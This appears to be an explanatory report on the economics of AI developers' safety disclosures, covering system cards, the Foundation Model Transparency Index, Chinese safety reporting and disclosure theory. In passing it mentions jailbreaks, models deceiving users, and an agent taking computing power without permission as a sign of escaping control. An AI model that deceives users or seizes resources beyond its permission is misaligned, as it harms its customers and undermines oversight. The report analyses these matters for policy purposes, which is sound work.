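# Economic incentives for transparent AI safety reporting and benchmark documentation

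## What AI developers publish about safety and testing

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others; a frontier developer trains the most capable models. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes how the model scored on standard tests and what dangers the company looked for. The law now requires parts of this, but much of the rest is voluntary. A frank account of a model's weaknesses may win over a bank that wants to build on it, but may also help competitors and plaintiffs. A vague account costs little to write, and if customers cannot tell it from a careful one, the careful developer has wasted its money. Developers have disclosed considerably less than economists' "unraveling" argument predicts. According to that argument, sellers will reveal their quality without being forced to, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

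### The documents and their readers

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model and the tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) has sections on health questions, deceiving users, whether the models obey restrictions, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). A safety framework underlies these cards. It sets out the developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

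A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When they launch a model, most developers publish a table of its benchmark scores, often beside their rivals' scores. Incident reports describe what went wrong in testing or in use. Anthropic has added another type of document, a long argument about whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines that question claim by claim.

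These documents influence one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer that discloses incidents may therefore soon publish a worse risk rating for its own models.

Readers want different things from these publications. Users mostly see the benchmark table, if they see anything. Business customers build on the model and take on some of its risks, so they also need the terms of use and a log of changes. Investors look at the scores to judge who is ahead. Regulators compare the framework with what the company did, and researchers want the prompts and code to repeat a test. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the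 testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, so all of these readers depend largely on the developer's word.

### Results before and after safeguards

The results in a single system card can measure quite different things. Anthropic's September 22 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with gains in coding, scientific reasoning and long professional tasks. These are capability results, which are based on scores. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic table in which Opus 5.5 scored 62.3% and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, and advises treating vendors' numbers as claims.

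Risk tests assess whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, shows more clearly the evidence behind such a judgement. Anthropic gave participants two scenarios to work on with the model. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission had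 ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with this conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed it.

Anthropic also reports on its safeguards, which include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. For Opus 5.5, it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also said that it had chosen a wider safety margin for the time being and was still working to reduce the number of false alarms that resulted.

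The same card reports that Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models the company evaluated. This result is compatible with the earlier one because the tests measure different things. Testing without safeguards measures what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them or for whom the developer had switched them off, while testing with safeguards measures what an ordinary customer can get out of the product. An insurer considering what could happen if the safeguards fail needs the results without them. A company choosing a coding assistant cares mainly about the product as sold, including how often it blocks legitimate work.

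Anthropic offers the same model under two names, with different safeguards. The general public gets Fable, which has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted organizations get Mythos, which has looser ones. Their capability scores may be nearly identical even though the practical risk differs a great deal. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so for these models only the results without safeguards mean much. A safety figure is therefore close to useless unless the developer also states which safeguards, if any, were active during the test, and a developer that wants to look safe has an incentive to report results with safeguards on.

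### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Few counts of how many developers publish results of this kind have continued for several years. One is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general model on which others build products.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the latest results.

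The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as monitoring and rules of use. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The team asks each company to write its own report against the indicators. For some important companies that decline, the team compiles a report from public material. Two team members then score every indicator separately, and the company can respond. In 2025, the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. Company responses raised scores by 9.71 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer.

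In the December 2025 edition the team scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69.

| Company | Score | Main customers | Report prepared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | businesses | the company |
| Writer | 72 | businesses | the company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | businesses | the company |
| Anthropic | 46 | both | the index team |
| Google | 41 | both | the company |
| Amazon | 39 | businesses | the company |
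| OpenAI | 35 | both | the company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | both | the index team |
| Meta | 31 | consumers | the company |
| Alibaba | 26 | both | the index team |
| Mistral | 18 | both | the index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | consumers | the index team |
| xAI | 14 | both | the index team |

(In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

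The average had been 58 a year earlier, and the team announced the new edition in a Stanford HAI article, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The headline is only partly right, because the team also changed how it measured transparency. It had used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024. For 2025 it kept 9 unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. It also deliberately made the scoring stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now it must list the capabilities that it specifically optimized for in the later stages of training.

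The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time and averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall mean down. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to about 49, much less than the 17-point drop in the overall mean. Seven of the nine dropped, including Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

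The better evidence for a decline is that companies stopped publishing specific information. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74%. Some developers did become more secretive, but the difference between the scores of 58 and 41 does not measure by how much.

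No later edition of the index seems to have followed. The companies picked their flagship models in May 2025, so the scores cover the documentation for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer releases have long since replaced.

### What the scores suggest about incentives

Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results on release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest that the reason is commercial, because a capability score helps to sell the model, whereas a customer who later sues could use a published risk as evidence. They have not tested this inference about motives, but it fits the numbers well.

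Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat their capability tests. Such a release would make a score a verifiable disclosure, meaning a statement that others can check, while most scores are only claims. None of the 13 published how far its model's training data overlapped with the test questions. This overlap, called contamination, can make a score overstate the model's ability. Developers evidently see much more benefit in publishing a good score than in publishing the benchmark documentation needed to interpret it.

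Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. The four in the index score 68 on average, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two consumer companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for assurances because they take on risk from the model, and cite IBM's advertising of "enterprise-grade trust" in its Granite models. If they are right, business customers give developers a financial incentive to disclose.

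Comparisons between the business-focused and mixed companies need caution, because all four business-focused companies wrote their own reports and only two of the seven mixed companies did. Reports that companies wrote themselves average 54 points, while those that the index team compiled average 25. Part of the gap arises because a company can put unpublished facts into its own report, while the team can only look for what is already public. On 59% of the indicators about data, labor and computing, only companies that wrote their own reports earned points. Some of the gap probably also reflects real reticence among the other companies. On six indicators that depend on something anyone can find, such as public weights or a change log, the companies that wrote reports still did better, with 4.6 points against 3.5.

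One way to try to separate the two explanations is to compare only the seven companies that wrote their own reports. The four that focus on business customers still average 68, while Google, OpenAI and Meta average about 36, which favours the customer explanation. But Amazon, one of the four, scored 39, close to Google, so the whole gap comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. These three are not large frontier developers and may have fewer secrets that a rival would want. One company that declined to take part even told the team that this sort of transparency does not suit a company focused on business customers.

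A high score also need not mean good safety reporting. An indicator on the water that a training run consumed counts as much as one on whether the developer tested for risks before release. Only ten of the 100 indicators fall under the headings of risks and model safeguards. Writer scored 72 points overall but met 40% of the indicators under each of those headings. OpenAI scored 35 points overall, but both it and Anthropic met 60% of the indicators on risks and 80% of those on safeguards. The business-focused companies owe much of their lead to what they disclose about data and computing, where they earned around five times as many points as the others.

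Five large American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of frontier AI. All five scored between 31 and 46, while scores across all developers ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues read this as a sign of weak incentives, since the companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

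It is plausible that the five companies have similar scores because none gains from standing out, but the evidence for this is slight. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer outside the forum, scored 32 on a report compiled by the index team. That is close to the five companies' scores, even though DeepSeek has none of their supposed shared motives. The five are also more alike in their totals than in what they disclose. Meta met 20% of the indicators on risks and none of those on safeguards, while Anthropic and OpenAI did far better on both. The companies therefore do differentiate themselves on safety reporting, and if none gains from standing out, it is unclear why Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more. Anthropic's total might also have been higher had it written its own report. Wan and colleagues considered whether the forum coordinates its members' disclosures and knew of no evidence that it does.

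The Foundation Model Transparency Index elsewhere attributes differences in disclosure more to company priorities than to outside pressure, because scores vary so widely. IBM earned every available point on data, labor and computing, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's scores show that it could disclose this information despite competition and the threat of lawsuits, but not that disclosure would do as little harm to a frontier developer. Frontier developers do give reasons for withholding information. Google told the Index team that figures on computing power and model size, combined with other facts, could reveal its approach to competitors and to people with bad intentions. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence about protecting proprietary information. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these answers reflect real risk and how much they reflect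 habit.

The index itself has probably led companies to disclose more, because it asks them by name and publishes their scores. When the team first asked for reports in 2024, companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of those disclosures. However, the index seems to have influenced fewer companies in 2025 than in 2024.

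### Safety results for Chinese models

The index covers one flagship model per company. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, instead reviewed every release it could find from nine leading Chinese developers, from 2021 to September 15, 2026. It counted 857 releases, The Indian Express reported. For 31 of them (3.6%), it found a published safety result specific to that model, and for nine (1.1%), the result was available by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. It also found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with public tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

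The percentage is small partly because of the counting method. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and it did not apply the result for a main model to other sizes and versions in the same family. If a developer releases eight sizes of a model and publishes a safety test of only the largest, the other seven count as releases without a disclosure. The rule is defensible because a smaller version may behave differently, but the 3.6% figure is a share of all releases, not of the models people use most. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their shares because they name and divide their versions differently.

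The absence of published results also doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. SemiAnalysis looked only at what an outsider can verify and excluded general statements that a model had undergone safety training or evaluation. DeepSeek makes such statements in a general document, which describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models but gives no results that a reader could match to a release. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the system card for DeepSeek's v3.2 model, released in December 2025, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results. Some testing certainly takes place in China beyond what developers' own documents describe. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has run since April 2024, with developers taking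 part through an industry alliance.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States. The largest American developers may well be far more open, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety documents for some major releases, but a count that included every small and superseded American model might also look poor. The closest comparison is the index, which covers one flagship model per company. Neither of its two Chinese developers published risk results at release, nor did Amazon, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Writer or xAI.

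## When sellers reveal quality without being told to

Developers usually know much more than their customers about how safe their models are. Economists have studied markets with this kind of gap since Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked why a car that has just left the showroom sells for so much less than a new one. He explained that an owner soon learns whether the car is a bad one (a "lemon" in American slang), but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers then offer less, and more owners withdraw. Economists call this process adverse selection.

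In Akerlof's main example, the market disappears. Suppose the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 100 (Akerlof's scale ends at 2), owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times as much. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 60, only owners of cars below 60 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 30 and buyers will pay 45. At a price of 45, the average falls to 22.5 and buyers will pay about 34. Whatever the price, buyers will pay only three quarters of it, so nobody trades.

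Akerlof's argument about investment is more relevant to AI developers than his point that owners of good cars may keep them off the market, because a developer has no reason to withhold a safe model. When buyers judge every product by the average, a seller who improves one product raises the average slightly for all sellers and receives little of the benefit. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards is in this position if customers can't distinguish its model from a careless rival's. Akerlof counts both the cheated buyers' losses and the honest business that never takes place as costs of dishonesty.

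Adverse selection affects only the qualities that buyers can't observe. A company that wants a coding assistant can try several for a week and learn a lot about how well they write code. It won't learn whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or what the model does in a situation that arises once in a million uses. The market should therefore reward capability more reliably than safety, even among buyers who care about both. Akerlof also points out that a merchant who can identify and guarantee good cars could earn up to the full difference between the owner's lowest price and the buyer's highest. In principle, anyone who could credibly certify AI models would have a similar opportunity.

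### The unraveling argument

Akerlof's car owners cannot prove that a car is good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered sellers who can prove quality and concluded that they will reveal what they know.

Milgrom imagines a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them or be vague, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect any omission, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

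Suppose many developers sell models that differ only in safety, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own model's score and can prove it for free. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect, so a model with a proven score of 80 sells for 80.

If every developer stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. A developer whose model is worth 80 can earn more by proving it, as can every other developer above 50. Once they disclose, buyers know the remaining silent developers are between 0 and 50 and pay them only 25. Now every developer between 25 and 50 gains by disclosing, which lowers the price for silent developers to 12.5. The same reasoning then repeats. If the developers below some cutoff *t* stay silent, they each earn *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must earn the same whether it discloses or stays silent, so *t* = *t*/2, which holds only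 when *t* is zero, meaning that every developer except the very worst has a reason to disclose.

This works even if developers don't value honesty. A developer at 30 would prefer that everyone stayed silent, since it would then earn 50. But it can't stop better developers from disclosing, and once they do, it earns less than 30 by staying silent.

The argument needs several premises:

- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
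- Buyers can verify what the seller discloses.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers take silence as bad news.
- Buyers value the quality in question and will pay for it.

As the transparency index shows, disclosure among AI developers has not unraveled. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which the public lacks information. At least one premise of the unraveling argument must therefore fail. Which one fails matters because a testing standard, a liability rule and a disclosure law of the kind other industries have would each repair different premises.

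Voluntary disclosure depends on verification. If a developer can claim a safety of 90 without proof, a developer at 20 will claim the same, and buyers will ignore both. The market then returns to Akerlof's problem, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. DeepSeek's general assurances about testing and most published benchmark scores lack such proof. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information according to clear standards and independent parties check their safety claims.

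Warranties, also in Grossman's title, offer another solution. A seller who can't prove that a product is good can still promise to pay if it fails, and this promise costs more if the product is bad. For AI models, however, warranties can cover only failures that a customer can notice and put a price on.

### When proof costs money

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that even a modest cost of disclosure stops the unraveling partway. Suppose that proving a model's safety costs 10. A developer at the cutoff *t* now earns *t* − 10 by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 20, so the 80% of developers above 20 still disclose. The rest stay silent, and buyers pay 10 for their models, the true average for this group. A developer whose model is worth 15 stays silent because proving it would cost 10 and raise the price by only 5.

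Buyers understand what silence means, but they can't tell a silent developer with quality 15 from one with quality 2. In this example, the disclosure cutoff is always twice the cost of proof, so no developer discloses if proof costs 50 or more.

Whether developers disclose quality depends on the cost of testing relative to the money at stake. Testing a small, specialized model may cost nearly as much as testing a flagship that earns a hundred times more. If the best small model is worth only 20 more to buyers than the worst, a cost of 10 is enough to stop all developers of small models from disclosing. This may be one reason SemiAnalysis found so few safety results for Chinese models, since it counted many minor versions separately.

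If models' safety doesn't change, disclosure in the example only moves money from worse developers to better ones. The average model is still worth 50 to buyers, and when proof costs 10, developers spend an average of 8 per model on it. But disclosure could also make models safer, because developers that disclose are paid for improvements. If a developer raises its model's safety from 60 to 61 and proves it, it earns one more. A silent developer that goes from 12 to 13 earns nothing extra. Where silence is the rule, buyers can't see small gains in safety and so pay nothing for them.

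### Missing evidence and trusting buyers

Silence is also hard to interpret if the seller may have nothing to disclose. Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, analyzed this problem in 1985 for company managers who sometimes have private information, when investors can't tell whether they do.

Suppose that proof is free again, but half of all developers, good and bad alike, have no test results. Out of every 100 developers, these 50 are silent and have an average safety of 50. Of the other 50, the *t*/2 that fall below the cutoff *t* also stay silent, and their average safety is *t*/2. Buyers will pay the average across all silent developers, which is (2,500 + *t*²/4) / (50 + *t*/2). Setting this equal to *t* gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so the cutoff is about 41. Only 29 developers in 100 disclose, because buyers cannot tell silent developers with poor results from those that never tested.

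This fits AI quite well, since outsiders often can't tell whether a silent developer has run any tests. A developer that publishes may still have left something out. Milgrom describes a version of his game in which the salesman reports the most favorable data and withholds the rest. The buyer gets full disclosure only if he can detect every omission. A reader of a system card can hardly do that unless the developer committed beforehand to a list of tests. Developers make such commitments to some extent in their safety frameworks.

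However, a developer can choose to test. In the example, an untested developer earns 41 by staying silent. If it tested its model, it could disclose any result above 41 and hide anything lower, which would earn it about 59 on average. The option to test is therefore worth about 17. If testing costs less than that, every developer will test, buyers will know it, and the unraveling will resume. The excuse of having no evidence therefore works mainly when testing is expensive, when no accepted test exists, or when a developer fears having a bad result on file.

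Buyers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. The informed players' stated beliefs about how others would react were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, so withholding was mostly a sensible response to a trusting audience.

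Suppose half the buyers in the example are trusting in this way and pay 50 for any model whose developer is silent, while the skeptical half pay *t*/2. A silent developer then earns 25 + *t*/4 on average. Setting this equal to *t* gives a cutoff of 33. The trusting buyers then pay 50 for models whose safety averages about 17. If only a tenth of buyers were trusting, the cutoff would be 9.

Feedback probably helps with ordinary failures, because a business that buys models year after year will notice which suppliers disappoint it. It can't help much with disasters that have never happened. AI buyers also face a harder task than the players in the laboratory, who knew there was something to reveal. A customer who has never heard of tests for sabotage or for help with weapons won't notice that a system card omits them. The experiment by Jin and colleagues was not about AI and can only suggest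 how AI customers behave, though researchers have since studied buyers in a laboratory market for AI systems.

The history of data privacy suggests that trusting buyers can stay trusting for a long time. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) recounts how organizations released census data, film-viewing histories and student records that they described as anonymized. Some experts had doubts early on, but organizations took the danger more seriously only after researchers had identified real people in such data. By then, nobody could take back what was already public.

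In this example, though, trusting buyers and missing evidence can't raise the cutoff for disclosure above 50. Even if every buyer took silence to mean average quality, a developer that could prove a safety of 80 for free would still do so. The best developers will stay silent only if disclosure costs more than it adds to what buyers will pay.

### Harm that falls on other people

An unsafe model often harms people other than its buyer, so buyers may not pay for safety in full, as the discussion so far has assumed they do. Such harm is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price does not reflect it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as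 well as the people in the cars. Another of its examples is biased software for deciding whom to jail before trial, which harms the accused rather than the courts that buy it.

Let *s* be the share of a model's safety that buyers are willing to pay for. A developer at the cutoff now earns *s* × *t*, less the cost of proof, if it discloses, and *s* × *t*/2 if it stays silent. The cutoff becomes:

*t* = 2 × cost / *s*

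If proof costs 10 and *s* is 1, the cutoff is 20, as before. The cutoff rises to 40 if *s* is 0.5, and to 100 if *s* is 0.2, at which point nobody discloses. Even a developer with a perfect model would then gain nothing, because proof would raise the model's price from 10 to 20 but cost 10.

| Conditions | Cutoff | Average price of a silent developer's model | Developers that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
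| Free proof, skeptical and informed buyers | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Proof costs 10 | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| Half the buyers are trusting | 33 | 33 | 67% |
| Half the developers lack evidence | 41 | 41 | 29% |
| Proof costs 10, *s* = 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 60% |
| Proof costs 10, *s* = 0.2 | 100 | 10 | none |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real market, but they show that an externality can't stop disclosure on its own. If proof were free, the cutoff would be zero for any positive *s*, because every developer would still want its small premium. The externality makes the reward so small that ordinary costs outweigh it. It also weakens the incentive to test, since the option that was worth 17 to an untested developer is worth only about 3 when *s* is 0.2.

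The share varies greatly with the type of danger. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the customer suffers nearly all the harm, so *s* is close to 1. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, almost everyone harmed had no part in buying the model. A bank with 10,000 employees that cared only about them would count about 1/800,000 of a harm to all of humanity. Even that overstates the bank's motive to pay for a safer model, because it faces much the same danger whichever model it buys. Someone who wants to make a weapon can use the unsafe model whether or not the bank buys it.

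Customers' self-interest therefore does least to encourage disclosure about catastrophic risk, where the public has the most at stake. A health ministry cares a great deal whether a model has reached Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but a firm that wants its invoices processed hardly cares at all. Some tests matter to both customers and the public. An agent that takes computing power without permission costs the customer money, and the same behavior may be an early sign that a model is escaping control. A developer can use good results on a test for this behavior to attract customers.

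Stricter safeguards may even put some buyers off. In Milgrom's model, the buyer always wants more quality, but a safeguard that blocks dangerous biology requests also blocks some legitimate ones. A drug company might therefore take a description of strict safeguards as a sign that its own legitimate requests would be blocked. For such a customer, *s* is negative, and proof of the safeguards would lower the price it would pay.

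Yet Anthropic and OpenAI publish long accounts of their tests for catastrophic risk. If the analysis is right, they probably do so mainly because of regulators, investors, employees or their own convictions, rather than ordinary customers. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit but don't find this plausible, since people who care about the effects of their products run these companies, work for them and invest in them.

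### Reputation, liability and races

Reputation can raise *s* above the buyer's own share of the harm. Customers may avoid a supplier whose model has hurt others, because they disapprove or fear being associated with it. This only works if people can trace the harm to the model and the developer expects to stay in business long enough for the lost sales to matter. Both conditions are less likely to hold after a catastrophe than after a run of small failures.

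Liability is more complicated, because its effect on disclosure depends on who pays. If the law makes the companies that use a model compensate victims, they will want a safer model and proof of its safety, so *s* rises directly. If only the developer pays, it has a good reason to make the model safe, but its customers have no new reason to pay for proof. The reward for disclosure then has to come from insurers and investors, who share the developer's losses. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5% of it, and Askell and colleagues warn that companies may therefore give too little weight to such extreme risks.

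Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, also describe more generally when markets reward responsible development. The company must know how safe its product is. Buyers must be able to find out, before release or from what goes wrong afterwards, and must prefer safer products strongly enough to change what they buy. Failures must hurt the company through its reputation, lawsuits or tighter regulation. And the company must expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time.

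The authors doubt that AI meets these conditions. Buyers can't judge a complex model, any more than airline passengers can judge the software in the aircraft. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor method if the failure may be irreversible. The developer itself may not know how safe its model is, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can try every possible input. This problem is more serious than the one Dye describes, in which some sellers do have good evidence. If no reliable test exists, even a candid developer can disclose little more than its own uncertainty.

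Competition may make matters worse, because if one developer cuts back on testing to release sooner, its rivals can expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut back too. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, haven't raced to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation, they think, is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. They concede that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader. They were writing in 2019, when few laws dealt specifically with AI, and they present the race as a pessimistic scenario rather than a forecast.

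Cooperation is probably easier when companies trust each other and when a company loses little if others do not return its cooperation. A developer that is alone in publishing its safety results risks such a loss, because it gives information to rivals and gets none back, and readers cannot compare its bad results with anyone else's. When Anthropic raised its own risk rating, a casual reader might have concluded that a competitor with no published rating was safer. If all developers published, each would learn from the others and readers could compare their results.

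In the example, suppose that reciprocity halves the cost of disclosure from 10 to 5. With *s* at 0.2, the cutoff falls from 100 to 50, and half of the developers disclose where none did before. Reciprocity works only if each developer can check that the others are doing what they agreed to, so cooperation also depends on verifiable disclosure.

### What candor costs a developer

The "cost of proof" in the example stands for several things. Developers most often mention trade secrets, since a rival that reads about their methods may save the expense of working them out. The usual reply is that rivals already know much of this, because researchers take their knowledge with them when they change companies and competitors can study a released model by using it. That reply is convincing for the general approach but less so for details such as the composition of the training data. Safety results,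 however, usually reveal much less than a description of how the developer built the model, so the trade-secret objection is weakest for the disclosures that matter most to the public.

Software companies once made the same objection to openness about security. Hall and colleagues observe that the field has become more open despite this resistance, and that openness does not "appear to have crippled the industry". This observation covers only one industry and includes no comparison to show how it would have done under greater secrecy, but it is still evidence against the strongest predictions of harm.

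Developers also worry about helping attackers. The security field has argued about this since at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured its design. Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can slow attackers but object to relying on it. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a hidden design gets less scrutiny from people who would help repair it. The US standards agency NIST therefore chooses encryption methods through open competitions in which every entrant must publish its full design and outsiders try to break it.

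When researchers find a flaw in a product, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Many companies now pay for such reports. Coordinated disclosure could work for a jailbreak that a developer can block with a better classifier, but it works badly for a flaw that nobody can repair, such as missing safeguards in an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

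Hall and colleagues acknowledge several differences between AI and security. They mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI because its vulnerabilities are also hard to fix. If a model has memorized personal data, it is unclear whether a researcher should warn the developer, the data's owner or the people it describes. Publishing the measure a developer uses to judge its model may also make the measure easier to game, and Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel for this in security. But developers can often report a result without revealing the dangerous details behind it. In a system card, they can state that a model gave substantial help with a weapon, and describe who took part in the test and how graders scored their work, without printing the instructions.

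A frank system card may also be used in court as evidence that the developer knew of a danger, and a company that sells shares can face separate claims over misleading statements to investors. Withholding test results gives only limited protection, because an American court can order a company to hand them over, and a jury may judge the company more harshly for concealing a warning than for publishing it. A company that never tested has no results to hand over, so where liability depends on what the developer knew, the law can discourage testing as well as disclosure unless it also penalizes developers for failing to test.

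The most ordinary cost is staff time. Staff have to rerun the tests in a form fit for publication, write up the results, clear them with lawyers and answer questions. The wages are trivial for a frontier developer with billions in revenue, but may be noticeable for a small company. Delay can cost a frontier developer much more. If the documents have to be ready by launch day, a slow evaluation may hold back the product while a rival's goes on sale, and the developer loses any advantage of being first.

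Security researchers pressed for openness over decades, often against legal threats from the companies whose products they examined, and gradually established rules about whom to tell about flaws and when to publish. Customer demand did not drive the change. Hall and colleagues point out that most people who depend on encryption don't understand it, and that demand for transparency appeared weak even as transparency spread. This history suggests that developers can tolerate a good deal of openness, but it is not evidence that openness earns them money. Hall and colleagues see the same weak demand in AI and think legal or regulatory intervention could bring significant benefits.

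## Whether better documentation wins users

Candor could earn developers money if users prefer models they know more about. Researchers have tested this on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download, and in a laboratory market where people chose between good and bad AI systems. Both tests concern how useful a model is. Evidence on whether ordinary users want a safer model is weaker and comes mostly from studies of privacy and chatbot style.

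### Adding model cards on Hugging Face

The earliest direct test seems to date from November 2022. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face, which had about 75,000 models a month earlier. Each had no model card, or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each, or 28 hours in all. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week and 16 in the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

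Downloads might have risen anyway, so the team also tracked 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. It then calculated a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

The team first divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so that the most popular models would not dominate the results. If downloads then rise by 10% for the models with new cards and by 4% for the controls, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points. The method assumes that downloads in both groups would have followed the same trend without the new cards.

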